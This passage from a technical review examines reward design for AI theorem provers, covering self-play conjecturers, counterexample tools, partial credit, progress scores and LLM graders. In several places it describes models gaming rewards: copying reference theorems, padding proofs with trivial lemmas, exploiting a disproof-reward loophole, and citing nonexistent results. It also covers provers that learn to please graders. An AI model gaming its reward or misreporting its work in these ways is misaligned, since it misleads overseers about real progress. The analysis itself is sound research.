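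*CompassPlay* (2026) reports how much computation this took in a reimplementation of SOAR for programming tasks. Each update of the teacher required 16 short training runs and 17 evaluations. Every problem in a group of 64 received the same reward, so the reward did not indicate which problems had helped. Twenty updates took 109 GPU-hours (running time multiplied by the number of graphics processors). The student ended with lower accuracy on programming tasks than the untrained model, but this is weak evidence about SOAR itself because the reimplementation differed from the original in five ways and was run only once.

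A poor measure of learning can also reward the wrong kind of help. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trained tutoring models with a reward for how much a simulated student learned. Whether this reward favoured teaching over telling the student the answer depended on how the researchers measured learning. A conjecturer could similarly exploit a poor test, for example by proposing the test problems as practice.

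### Estimating improvement from gradients

*CompassPlay* avoids the extra training runs by estimating how much a problem would help. The estimate uses the prover's loss on a proof, which is low when the prover assigns the proof a high probability. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would rise if each of the model's weights increased. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction.

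Let g be the gradient for a proof of the proposed statement, and let g_ref be the gradient for a reference proof. After a small training step of size η on the proposed statement, the loss on the reference proof falls by roughly

```
η · ⟨g, g_ref⟩
```

The angle brackets mean that one multiplies the corresponding numbers in the two lists and adds the results. This sum can be large just because g is large, so the conjecturer's reward is the cosine, which depends only on direction:

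```
reward = ⟨g, g_ref⟩ / (‖g‖ · ‖g_ref‖)
```

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. In a model with only two weights, let g_ref be (1, 0). A statement with gradient (3, 4) has a sum of 3 and a cosine of 0.6. A statement with gradient (2, 0) has a smaller sum, 2, but a cosine of 1, because its gradient points in the same direction as g_ref.

The method needs a verified proof on both sides, so it can't use an unsolved target as the reference. In the Lean experiments, the conjecturer was given a theorem that the prover had already solved, and the reference was the prover's own proof. The reward therefore favoured statements that would make the prover better at something it could already do. SGS directs the conjecturer towards unsolved theorems, but doesn't measure whether the practice helps.

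The conjecturer soon learned to match the reference by copying it. After 75 rounds, 96% of the conjectures that qualified for a reward were nearly identical to the theorem the conjecturer had read. In a closer check at round 39, 77.5% differed only in the names of the theorem or its variables.

To discourage copying, CompassPlay multiplies the cosine by 1 − J, where J is the number of distinct symbols the two statements share, divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose the prover has solved "6 ∣ n^3 + 5*n" and the conjecturer proposes "6 ∣ m^3 + 5*m". Counting only the symbols shown, the two share 7 of 9, so the copy earns at most 0.22. The product lemma "6 ∣ (n-1)*n*(n+1)" shares 5 of 12 with the solved statement and earns more than the copy if its cosine is above 0.38. With this factor, near-copies fell below 0.5% of conjectures in later rounds.

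On the same 3,323 theorems as SGS, the combined reward led to 2,031 solved theorems after 150 rounds, compared with 2,010 for a reward for difficulty alone. CompassPlay reached 2,010 after 93 rounds, with 40% fewer GPU-hours. Progress was slow by then, so a lead of just 21 theorems was equivalent to many rounds of training. *CompassPlay* reports only one run per method in Lean, so either result could be due to chance.

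Its programming experiments are more reliable, with three runs for each of the two rewards. The reference was a fixed set of 32 mathematics problems with solutions, which the conjecturer never saw and so could not copy. Average accuracy on programming tests was 58.4% with the reward that used this set and 56.9% with the difficulty reward, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.7 points. On mathematics tests the averages were 50.4% and 47.7%, but one of the standard deviations was 2.9 points. Part of the gain in mathematics may also come from the reference solutions, which the difficulty reward did not use.

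### Can self-play keep finding new theorems?

Chen and Li prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of theorems a prover can solve grows exponentially with the number of rounds. They represent theorems as points in an infinite network, where no prover of the type in question has very different success rates on two linked theorems. Their conjecturer earns no reward. It starts from known theorems and moves to linked ones at random.

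The proof rests on five assumptions:

- The system starts with a supply of theorems whose proofs it knows.
- Training on enough examples from a collection of theorems with known proofs produces a prover that solves nearly all of that collection. More precisely, it proves at least a share 1 − ε of them with a success rate of p or more.
- The success rates on linked theorems differ by at most p/2.
- The conjecturer can find all the theorems linked to a given one.
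- Every finite set of theorems has many links leading out of it. The number of outgoing links must be at least 1/κ of the total obtained by counting the links at each theorem in the set, with the same constant κ for every set.

In each round, the conjecturer moves from theorems the prover has mastered to linked ones. If p is 50%, the prover already succeeds on these new theorems at least 25% of the time, so it can find proofs by repeated attempts. It then trains on them until its success rate is again at least 50% on nearly all of them. After t rounds, the number of theorems it can prove is, with high probability, at least

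```
c · ( (1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)) )^(2t)
```

where c depends on the starting theorems and the network. If κ = 2 and ε = 5%, this lower bound grows by about 18% per round and doubles roughly every four rounds. If ε reaches 12.5%, the bound stops growing.

The assumption about outgoing links is strong. It fails for the chain "6 divides n³ + 5n", "6 divides n³ + 11n", "6 divides n³ + 17n" and so on in both directions, where each statement is linked to the one before and the one after. Counting two links per statement, a block of 100 neighbouring statements has a total of 200, of which only two lead out of the block. Longer blocks have an even smaller share, so no single κ works for all of them. A prover that moved along this chain would still find new theorems, but far more slowly than the result guarantees.

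Even if the number of theorems a prover can solve grows exponentially, it may not get closer to a particular target, since most of those theorems could be slightly different arithmetic exercises. Chen and Li therefore also measure diversity, by counting the theorems within a few links of the solved ones in the network. A prover that has solved six theorems in two distant parts of the network has more new theorems within reach than one that has solved six close together.

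Chen and Li propose a conjecturer that looks a few links ahead and chooses moves that increase this diversity. Suppose a network consists of clusters of 1,000 tightly linked theorems, and each theorem also has links to three other clusters. A random move leaves the cluster about 0.3% of the time, while the new conjecturer leaves it about 75% of the time. Chen and Li prove that the conjecturer spreads efficiently through such networks, but they have no similar guarantee for less regular ones. The method also requires a map of which theorems are linked, which SGS and CompassPlay don't have.

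## What can checked examples tell a prover?

A single counterexample refutes a general statement, but no number of passed checks can prove one that covers infinitely many cases. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it equals 41². Some false claims hold for many more cases. George Pólya conjectured in 1919 that, for any x above 1, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to x have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated factors. The smallest x for which this fails is 906,150,257.

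### How much a passed test is worth

Suppose a false statement fails on a fraction f of all inputs. If a program draws k inputs independently, the statement passes every test with probability (1−f)^k. With f = 1% and k = 100, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Share of inputs on which the statement fails | Chance of passing 100 tests | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance of a failure |
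|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | almost 0 | 29 |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 2,995 |

How much to trust a lemma that passes its tests also depends on what share of the prover's proposed lemmas are false. If half of the proposed lemmas are false and each false one fails on 1% of inputs, a lemma that passes 100 tests has about a 73% chance of being true.

The share f depends on how the program draws its inputs. For example, random values of n below 40 will never refute the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime.

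### Programs that search for counterexamples

Isabelle has two tools that search for counterexamples, mainly to save users from trying to prove false statements. One of them, Quickcheck, is modelled on a Haskell testing tool. It turns a statement into a program and runs it on many inputs. *Automatic Proof and Disproof in Isabelle/HOL* (Blanchette, Bulwahn and Nipkow) reports that Quickcheck can check millions of cases within seconds.

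Random inputs work badly when few of them satisfy the hypotheses or when most fall outside the range that matters. Blanchette and colleagues give the example of a claim, containing a typo, about the entry at position n of two joined lists. Random values of n were almost always past the end of the lists, so hundreds of tests typically missed the error. Trying all small inputs in order exposed it immediately, with two lists of one element each. Quickcheck now does this by default, although the number of inputs grows quickly with their size. It can also analyse the hypotheses and generate inputs that satisfy them.

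Testing one value at a time cannot refute a claim that some number exists. For example, "every natural number n equals m + 1 for some natural number m" fails at n = 0, but a tester would have to rule out every m. Quickcheck has a third method, narrowing, that leaves m unspecified and shows that m + 1 is never 0.

Isabelle's other tool, Nitpick, uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. To make the natural numbers finite, Nitpick keeps 0 to K − 1 and treats all larger numbers as undefined. A claim about every n then evaluates to false if it fails for some n below K, and usually to "unknown" otherwise. Nitpick could represent the counterexample 41² only if K were greater than 1,681. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019) notes that Nitpick works best on finite combinatorial problems. *Theorem and Algorithm Checking for Courses on Logic and Formal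 Methods* (2019) warns that an optional "unsound mode" may also report invalid counterexamples. A training system should therefore have the kernel confirm a counterexample before penalising the prover.

Lean's tool, plausible, supplies a proof with each counterexample and tries to shrink the counterexample. Plausible's *Testable Class* lists three possible results: success, failure and "gave up", which means that the tool could not generate a valid input. A reward must not count "gave up" as a pass. If a hypothesis is contradictory, such as "n³ + 5n is odd", the tool never tests the conclusion.

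Plausible can only test a claim if it can generate inputs and compute whether the claim holds for them. It handles simple types well. In its introductory example, it refutes the claim that any two arrays of equal size are equal by finding the arrays [0] and [1]. Much of mathematics is harder to test. Bayer (2024) asked about tools that generate counterexamples in *Model finding/Automatic counter example generation in Lean*, and Lean developers knew of nothing like Nitpick for Lean. Kevin Buzzard hoped that Plausible's predecessor would one day refute claims about topological spaces by trying random spaces with three points.

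Newer tools make it easier to generate suitable inputs. Specimen extends plausible by automatically writing generators for certain kinds of relation. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (Ng, Mittelman and colleagues, 2026) presents a Lean framework for proving facts about a generator's distribution. Such a proof could show that a generator produces enough of the inputs on which a claim is likely to fail.

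### Refuted subgoals

Checking n = 1 is enough to stop a prover from spending its remaining attempts on the false goal "12 divides n³ + 5n".

False subgoals are common, as Li and colleagues found with Goedel-Code-Prover's counterexample tests. The system discarded 46.4% of its runs on the Verina benchmark, and about a third on two other benchmarks, because at least one lemma had a counterexample. The tests also refuted 47 of the 427 benchmark tasks (11%), which no prover could have proved. These figures show how much hopeless work the tests prevented, but not how many additional proofs the system found as a result.

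A refutation can also help training by locating a mistake. If a true goal led to a false subgoal, the step between them was wrong, and the system can penalise that step alone. It can also train its value estimate for the false subgoal towards 0. This would help an estimator that may overrate false goals, such as QEDCartographer's.

The system should test the target theorem first, because if the target is false, no proof step caused the failure. It should also not reward subgoals merely because the tests found no counterexample. Otherwise, the prover could earn more reward by choosing subgoals that `plausible` cannot test.

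### Proving the negation

If the system accepts a proof of a statement's negation as a refutation, the prover can receive a positive reward for it, so false statements in the training set become useful. For the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem mentioned earlier, the prover could earn a reward with the counterexample 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

AlphaProof and Goedel-Prover-V2 train on disproofs. The prover in *h1* can choose between a proof and a disproof during an attempt. For a disproof, its instructions require a counterexample checked in Lean or a proof of the negation, and they warn against concluding that a statement is false because the prover cannot prove it.

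The prover must negate the whole theorem, including "for every n":

```
theorem claim.disproof : ¬ ∀ n : ℕ, 12 ∣ n^3 + 5*n := by
  intro h
  exact absurd (h 1) (by norm_num)
```

The proof assumes the claim for every n, applies it to n = 1, and uses `norm_num`, a tactic that evaluates numerical expressions, to show that 12 does not divide 6. If the prover had put the "not" after "for every n", it would have had to prove that 12 never divides n³ + 5n. That is also false, because n = 4 gives 84, which is 12 × 7.

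### Training a model to find counterexamples

Finding a counterexample can itself be so hard that a prover learns little from an outcome reward. In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) addressed this with partial credit. They produced about 575,000 candidate problems by taking proved Lean theorems and dropping one hypothesis from each. Some of the resulting statements may still be true, since a theorem can have an unnecessary hypothesis.

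If the new statement is false, every counterexample must violate the dropped hypothesis, because otherwise the original theorem would apply. Li and colleagues reward a candidate x for meeting this necessary condition as well as for being a full counterexample:

```
reward = 0.8 · (1 if Lean accepts a proof that x is a counterexample)
       + 0.2 · (1 if Lean accepts a proof that x violates the dropped hypothesis)
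```

Consider the true theorem "if 8 divides n, then 12 divides n³ + 5n". Dropping the hypothesis gives the false claim that 12 divides n³ + 5n for every n. If the proofs use the proposed number, the rewards are:

| Proposed n | n³ + 5n | Does 12 divide it? | Does 8 divide n? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | No | No | 1.0 |
| 4 | 84 | Yes | No | 0.2 |
| 8 | 552 | Yes | Yes | 0 |

One 8-billion-parameter model proposed the counterexamples and another with 7 billion parameters wrote the proofs. Both improved through expert iteration, with the rewards as weights on the training examples. On 3,000 held-out problems, the success rates were:

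| Reward | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 9 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full counterexamples only | 43% | 46% | 47% |
| With partial credit | 49% | 52% | 54% |

This is good evidence for partial credit. A six-point gap on 3,000 problems is too large to be explained by which problems happened to be in the test set, although results could also vary between training runs.

The reward has a loophole because the second part requires only a proof that some number violates the dropped hypothesis. If the first model proposes n = 8, the second can use n = 1 in its proof and still earn the 0.2. The first part has the same weakness. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report that the smaller model often failed to use the proposed counterexample. Requiring a proof about the proposed number itself would close the loophole.

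*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) tests proposed counterexamples directly, using a short Python program that a language model writes for each conjecture. The same program is used throughout training. However, the language model may mistranslate the conjecture when writing the program, whereas a Lean proof refers to the formal statement itself.

Li and colleagues also tested their trained models on 3,000 suspect steps from another system's attempted proofs. The models refuted 213 with one attempt per step and 295 with nine, compared with 144 and 234 for the best other provers. This test is the closest to what a prover needs during a search, and the improvement is substantial. But even with nine attempts, the models refuted fewer than 10% of the steps, so many false subgoals would probably still go undetected.

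### When a finite check is a proof

Northeastern University's *Lecture 37* teaches that testing comes closer to proof as the space of possible inputs shrinks. If a theorem reduces to finitely many cases, checking all of them completes the proof.

The running example has such a reduction. The remainder of n³ + 5n on division by 6 depends only on the remainder of n, so it is enough to check six cases. In Lean, `ZMod 6` is arithmetic with remainders on division by 6, and the tactic `decide` can check them all:

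```
example : ∀ m : ZMod 6, m^3 + 5*m = 0 := by
  decide
```

Another reduction needs only four checks. Let f(n) = n³ + 5n. For any cubic polynomial,

```
f(n+4) = 4·f(n+3) − 6·f(n+2) + 4·f(n+1) − f(n)
```

By this identity, if 6 divides four consecutive values, it also divides the next one, and so on. The values at n = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 6, 18 and 42, all divisible by 6, so the theorem holds for every natural number. Once the prover has the identity, the three checked examples are three of the four cases it needs.

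The four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any map, is a well-known example of a much larger reduction. Georges Gonthier's 2005 formal proof reduces the problem to 633 configurations and checks each by computer. After such a reduction, the share of cases checked is a meaningful measure of progress. But computers can often check the cases quickly, so most of the credit should go to finding and proving the reduction.

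### When the score is a result in itself

Examples are also more useful when the task is to build an object. A cap set is a set of points in a grid with three positions in each direction, with no three points on a line (lines may wrap around the edges). Mathematicians want to know how large such a set can be. A valid set of 500 points proves that the maximum is at least 500, and a valid set of 501 raises that lower bound to 501.

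Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in 2023, used this size as a score. A language model wrote programs that built cap sets, and another program checked and scored the results. The model then tried to improve the best programs. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, up from the previous record of 496. AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system that also improves programs by their scores, arranged 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions so that they all touch a central sphere. The previous record was 592.

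A search for a counterexample can also use a graded score. If a conjecture says that some quantity never exceeds 10, a candidate that reaches 9.8 may be a better starting point than one that reaches 6. In 2021, Adam Zsolt Wagner used reinforcement learning with this kind of score to refute conjectures about graphs. But a score of 9.8 does not disprove the conjecture, and if the conjecture is true, no candidate will exceed 10. A high score also does not prove an upper limit, so the set of 512 points does not rule out a set of 513.

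### Rewarding the number of cases checked

A general theorem has no such score. If a prover earned 1 for a proof and 0.01 for each value of n at which it checked the running example, 200 checks would earn twice as much as a proof. Capping the reward for checks would prevent this, but a prover could still earn as much for a false claim as for a true one. For example, if the full reward required 40 successful checks, a prover could earn it for the false claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime. The prover would also learn little from the checks, because `norm_num` can do each one.

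The argument for the following repairs is theoretical. One option is to require a single proof that works for many cases, including some chosen after the prover has written it. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) does something similar to save computation. Its models write one joint proof for several candidate answers, and during GRPO training the system checks the proof on the first two valid values. In the running example, however, `norm_num` would also meet this requirement, because it can verify the claim for any particular number without giving a general reason why the claim is true.

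The system could instead require a proof in which n remains a variable. A proof for all numbers of the form 6k + 1 covers infinitely many cases, and six proofs of this kind, one for each remainder, would prove the theorem. For claims about objects that come in different sizes, such as square matrices, the system could reward a proof that covers every size, or one that derives the claim for each size from the claim for the size before.

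Induction does the same for natural numbers, but the starting case matters. The step from k to k + 1 in the running example works equally well for the claim "6 divides n³ + 5n + 1", which is false for every n. Checking n = 0 distinguishes the two claims, because the original expression equals 0 and the altered one equals 1. A system could therefore give credit for the step only if the starting case also holds, but by then the prover has proved the whole theorem.

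Examples can also suggest a proof, even if the prover gets no reward for checking them. For n = 1 to 5, dividing n³ + 5n by 6 gives 1, 3, 7, 14 and 25. Subtracting n leaves 0, 1, 4, 10 and 20, which are the values of (n−1)n(n+1)/6. A prover that recognises this pattern has found the product lemma.

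## Can a scoring rule or a language model judge how far a proof has come?

A prover can make progress that Lean's report doesn't show. Suppose two unfinished proofs of the running example each compile with a single `sorry`. The first still needs a proof of the product lemma, "6 divides (n−1)n(n+1)", and the second still needs a proof of the restated theorem, "6 divides 5n + n³". Lean gives the same report on both, although the first is nearly finished and the second has barely begun. Adding a written plan, such as a comment about proving divisibility by 2 and by 3 separately, doesn't change the report either.

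Some systems estimate a proof's progress with a hand-written rule or use a language model to judge it, much as SGS uses its Guide to judge practice statements.

### Points for each edit

*IneqAgent* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses both a fixed rule and a language model to judge progress on proofs of inequalities in Lean. A language model extends an unfinished proof, usually by adding a lemma, and a search program decides which unfinished proof to extend next. An edit that completes the proof scores 1, and an edit that fails Lean's check scores 0. Any other edit gets the average of the rule's score and a language model's score.

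The rule adds up points and limits the total to between 0 and 0.95. Apart from penalties for timeouts and errors, these are its terms:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| The file compiles | +0.35 |
| The text changed | +0.10 (−0.12 if it did not) |
| Each `sorry` removed | +0.18, up to 0.30 (the same amount is lost for each one added) |
| Each `sorry` still in the file | −0.04, up to −0.20 |
| Each new line that begins with `have`, `lemma` or a similar keyword | +0.05, up to 0.20 |
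| The text changed and compiles, but has no such new line | +0.03 |

The other score comes from a language model that compares the proof before and after the edit. On its scale, 0 means no progress, 0.25 a small credible step, 0.5 a substantial step, and 1 a complete proof. The prompt includes an instruction not to reward longer text or cosmetic changes.

Consider a file in which the whole proof of the running example is one `sorry`. A useful edit adds the product lemma with a short proof, and a cosmetic edit adds only a comment. A third edit pads the file with four trivial lemmas, from "6 divides 6" to "6 divides 24". The `sorry` for the target stays in all three. If the language model gives the useful edit 0.5 and the others 0, the scores are:

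| | Product lemma | Comment | Four trivial lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Text changed | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One `sorry` left | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| New lines with `have` | 0.05 | 0 | 0.20 |
| No such line | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| **Score from the rule** | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Score from the language model | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.305 |

The rule gives the lemma and the comment nearly the same score, and it gives the padding a higher score than either. Only the language model's score puts the lemma first. If the model also wrongly rated the padding as a substantial step, the padding would rank first with 0.555.

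The rule also undervalues planning. An edit might state the product lemma and the identity and derive the target from them, but leave both unproved. This replaces one `sorry` with two, so the rule gives the edit 0.29, less than it gives the comment. Counting open goals penalises a good case split for the same reason.

### How much the scores matter in the search

IneqAgent uses these scores only to steer its search, not to train a model, so scoring mistakes do less harm. The search averages the scores along each branch, so ten comments score no higher than one, whereas a reward that added the scores up would favour padding.

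The search also revisits branches with low scores. It chooses the branch with the highest value of

```
mean score + 1.414 · √( ln(N + 1) / (n + 1) ) − penalty
```

where N counts the visits to the parent and n the visits to the branch. Suppose the parent has had 10 visits, the product lemma's branch 3 and the comment's branch 1. The middle term is 1.09 for the lemma and 1.55 for the comment. This difference outweighs the 0.26 between their scores, so the search tries the comment's branch again. The penalty should eventually discourage a branch that makes no progress. But any changed file that still compiles counts as progress if it is a valid unfinished proof, so adding another comment could reset the penalty.

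He and colleagues tested the parts of the system on 186 inequality problems, using the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a two-hour limit per problem. The symbolic tools in the table are programs that find exact algebraic proofs of inequalities.

| Version | Problems solved | Mean model cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with Lean feedback | 168 | 4.7 cents |
| With tree search | 170 | 2.2 cents |
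| With symbolic tools | 170 | 2.9 cents |
| With both | 175 | 1.4 cents |

The tree search solved two more problems without the symbolic tools and five more with them. This small gain can't all be credited to the scores, because a search that ignored them and spread its attempts evenly might have done as well. He et al. did not test such a search, or one that scored with only the rule or only the language model. The savings are larger, but each mean covers a different set of solved problems.

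The gain also depends on the language model. Without a cost limit, a general coding agent with access to Lean solved as many problems as IneqAgent when both used GPT-5.5, and more when both used Kimi-K3 or Qwen3.8-Flash.

### Ranking unfinished proofs

Judging which of two proofs is more promising may be easier for a language model than giving either one a numerical score. AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system for open problems, uses such comparisons (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*).

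Several copies of a prover based on Gemini 3.1 Pro work in parallel and store their unfinished proofs, called sketches, in a shared database. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, repeatedly ranks sets of seven sketches. It is instructed to give priority to the overall strategy, then to the quality of the gaps. A sketch may leave out routine steps, but not the central idea. By this standard, the sketch that lacks only the product lemma should rank above the one that lacks the restated theorem.

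The system turns the rankings into Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. It estimates a strength λ for each sketch, such that sketch i should rank above sketch j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ). The rating is then

```
Elo = 1200 + 400 · log₁₀(λ)
```

A sketch ten times as strong as another has a rating 400 points higher and should win 10 of 11 comparisons. To choose the next sketch to work on, the system takes the 64 with the highest ratings, rescales these ratings to a number q between 0 and 1, and computes

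```
priority = q + 0.2 · √V / (v + 1)
```

Here v is the number of times the system has chosen this sketch and V is the total for all 64. If V is 100 and the system has chosen the top sketch nine times, that sketch has a priority of 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. The lowest-rated sketch has a priority of 2 if the system has never chosen it and 1 if it has chosen it once. The search therefore tries almost every sketch in this group once and then returns mostly to the highest-rated ones.

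A rating only compares sketches with each other, so one sketch for a problem ranks first even if all of them are hopeless. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the top sketches for a random sample of problems that the system had failed to solve. Many had moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the target in a slightly different form, even though the prover's instructions forbade this. Others relied on unproved lemmas that the prover labeled as known results, but no such results existed. The rater's instructions list circular reasoning and missing central ideas as serious flaws, so the rater either missed these flaws or had no better sketches to choose from.

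### The same problems without ratings

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full system on 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It solved nine, for a few hundred dollars each. They then tried three simpler versions on those nine problems. The simplest, agent A, consists of independent provers that edit a proof, read Lean's error messages and try again. Agent B can also use AlphaProof to fill gaps. Agent C instead adds the shared database with ratings. The full system, agent D, has both.

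Agent A also solved all nine problems. The table shows how often each version succeeded in ten attempts, each using ten provers. For A and B, the researchers formed these attempts by grouping 100 separate runs.

| Erdős problem | A: Lean feedback only | B: with AlphaProof | C: with rated sketches | D: with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12(i) | 10 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| 125 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 138 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
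| 152 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

On each of the other five problems, every version succeeded at least nine times. Adding rated sketches without AlphaProof never raised the success rate. With AlphaProof, rated sketches seem to have helped on problem 125, where D succeeded five times and A once. If the two agents were equally good, a gap this large would appear about 14% of the time. The evidence that D did worse than A on problem 152 is stronger.

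The full system saved money on the hardest problems. Its proofs of 125 and 138 cost between a fifth and a half as much as those of the simpler agents A and B, but it was about half as cost-efficient on most of the others. The savings may not come from the ratings, because the full system, agent D, also stores every proved or refuted subgoal so that one prover can use another's work. A version that chose sketches at random from the same database would show how much the ratings add, but Tsoukalas and colleagues did not report one. They did test the full system with a single prover, which chose its next sketch from the database instead of continuing with its last one. This version did worse than agent A, which suggests that the database is useful mainly for coordinating several provers.

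The results on these nine problems don't establish which version would solve more open problems, because the nine are the ones D had already solved. Nobody ran A on the other 344, some of which it might have solved. This selection favours D, so A's success on all nine is still impressive. The sample is also effectively smaller than nine, because it includes two pairs of related questions (12(i) and 12(ii), 741(i) and 741(ii)). *h1* compares its own prover with AlphaProof Nexus on several of these problems, but all its attempts at problem 125, where D had its clearest lead, ended in Lean timeouts, so it adds no evidence there.

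The choice of language model mattered far more than the ratings. When Tsoukalas and colleagues replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro in agent A with Gemini 3.0 Flash or another small model, the agent solved none of the nine problems. Gemini 3.0 Flash also rates the sketches, and a stronger rater might give more useful advice.

### Marks for proofs in ordinary language

No compiler can check a proof written in ordinary language, so someone has to read it. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, human markers give each solution 0 to 7 marks, using a rubric that lists the partial results that deserve credit. A rubric for the running example might give 2 marks for the identity n³ + 5n = (n−1)n(n+1) + 6n, 3 for showing that 6 divides the product, and 2 for the conclusion.

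Such a rubric fits only one route to the proof. A student who uses induction might prove the case n = 0 and reduce the inductive step to showing that 6 divides 3k(k + 1) + 6. This attempt lacks only the remark that k(k + 1) is even, but the rubric above gives it no marks. A fair grader needs a separate rubric for each route, or enough mathematical judgement to recognise equivalent progress.

Checking only the final answer is much easier than checking the proof, but it gives little information about the proof. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, started from a model with 30 billion parameters that answered about 69% of the problems in one olympiad benchmark correctly. The same model earned only 6.2% of the marks on the harder half of another benchmark, in which whole proofs are graded.

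### Training a grader to find gaps

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that learns both to write proofs and to grade them. Its grader, called a verifier, has to identify the problems in a proof as well as score it. If training checks only the score, it won't catch a verifier that identifies the wrong problem. Given a proof of the running example that doesn't show divisibility by 3, the verifier could give the correct low score but mark a valid step as the error.

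*DeepSeekMath-V2* therefore adds meta-verification, a second check of whether the problems the verifier flags are real. The paper reports that this greatly reduced the number of invented problems. The prover is also trained to look for problems in its own proof and fix them before submitting the final version.

As the prover improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, and the verifier needs labels for more difficult proofs to keep up. Instead of relying on people for these labels, the system spends more computation on checking the proofs and trains the verifier on the results. Training alternates between the prover and verifier roles, so if the prover finds a weakness in the verifier, it may face a better verifier in the next round.

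Having a verifier read a proof several times catches more real gaps but also produces more false reports, so the reported gaps need a second check, meta-verification. Suppose the verifier finds a real gap in 30% of readings and reports a nonexistent one in a correct proof in 10% of readings. If the readings were independent, eight of them would find the real gap 94% of the time, but would also produce at least one false report for 57% of correct proofs. If meta-verification dismissed 90% of the false reports and 10% of the real ones, eight readings would still catch 92% of flawed proofs and would wrongly reject only 8% of correct ones. In practice the readings are not independent, because the same model may overlook the same gap every time.

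### A grader as the outcome reward

After a stage that rewarded correct answers, Li and colleagues trained their model, SU-01, with DeepSeekMath-V2 as the grader. The grader read each complete solution to a mathematics problem and gave 1 if the argument was valid, rigorous and complete, and 0 otherwise. It served the same role as the kernel in Lean. Because it gave no partial credit, the model still learned nothing from a problem when all eight attempts failed.

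The system did use failed proofs in another way. If fewer than half of the attempts at a problem passed, it turned the failed ones into new tasks, in which the model had to criticise the old proof and write a corrected one. The model earned a reward only if the new proof passed. The system also stored rare successes and later showed them to the model again.

This stage raised SU-01's score on the harder half of the proof benchmark from 25.2% to 38.1%, while its score on the easier half stayed at about 77%. Li and colleagues introduced the grader, the repair tasks and the stored successes together, so the grader's own contribution is unknown.

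A grader's mistakes matter most on problems that the prover rarely solves. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of correct proofs. The table shows what share of the accepted proofs would be correct:

| Share of attempts that are correct | Grader accepts 5% of wrong proofs | Grader accepts 0.1% of wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 89% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 16% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 49% |

When 1% of a model's proofs are correct, a grader that accepts 5% of wrong proofs would mostly reward wrong proofs. Storing rare successes makes this worse. SU-01's training stores a proof when exactly one of eight attempts passes. On a problem the model cannot solve, the same grader would pass exactly one of eight attempts 28% of the time. The system would then store the wrong proof and replay it until at least four of eight new attempts pass. If the grader keeps accepting the same mistake, the model can meet this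 condition by learning the wrong proof.

These error rates are illustrative. Before training, Li and colleagues removed problems that were too hard for the model, which reduces the danger. They also argue that a lone success is more trustworthy when the grader checks the whole proof instead of only the answer, though they acknowledge that some errors remain.

### Do models and people agree on partial marks?

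A grader that reliably separates complete proofs from wrong ones may still be poor at giving partial credit. Suppose human markers give 60 of 100 solutions no marks, 30 full marks and 10 something in between. A model that gives full marks to the same 30 and no marks to the rest agrees with the markers 90% of the time, but never gives partial credit. A useful test would include only the solutions with partial marks, or check whether the model ranks two unfinished attempts at the same problem in the same order as people do.

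SU-01's olympiad results can't answer this question. Li and colleagues tested the model on the 12 problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. An automatic grader marked its direct solutions, and human experts marked the solutions it produced after repeatedly checking and revising its work. The two kinds of marker therefore read different solutions:

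| | 2025 International Olympiad, problems 1–6 | 2026 USA Olympiad, problems 1–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct solutions, automatic marks | 1, 7, 1, 6, 6, 0 | 7, 0, 0, 7, 0, 1 |
| Revised solutions, human marks | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 0 | 7, 0, 7, 7, 7, 7 |

The human experts gave only full marks or none, so all five partial marks came from the automatic grader. These results don't show whether a person would also have given 6 marks to the solutions of problems 4 and 5, or 1 mark to the solution of problem 1.

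### Provers that learn to please the grader

A prover trained on a grader's verdicts can learn to get better verdicts without writing better proofs. Li and colleagues guard against the crudest ways of doing this. Before grading, a program checks each response for severe repetition, unbalanced markers around the model's reasoning, and stray formatting codes that the grader might mistake for part of its own instructions. If it finds any of these, it replaces the response with a harmless fallback answer. They do not report how often the program replaced a response or how training would have gone without the filter.

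The filter does not catch a well-formatted proof that uses a confident phrase to hide a gap or cites a theorem that does not exist. AlphaProof Nexus cited nonexistent theorems without being trained on its ratings. In Lean, such citations can't lead to a false success because the kernel requires a proof of the cited theorem, but a grader of ordinary-language proofs has to detect that the theorem does not exist.

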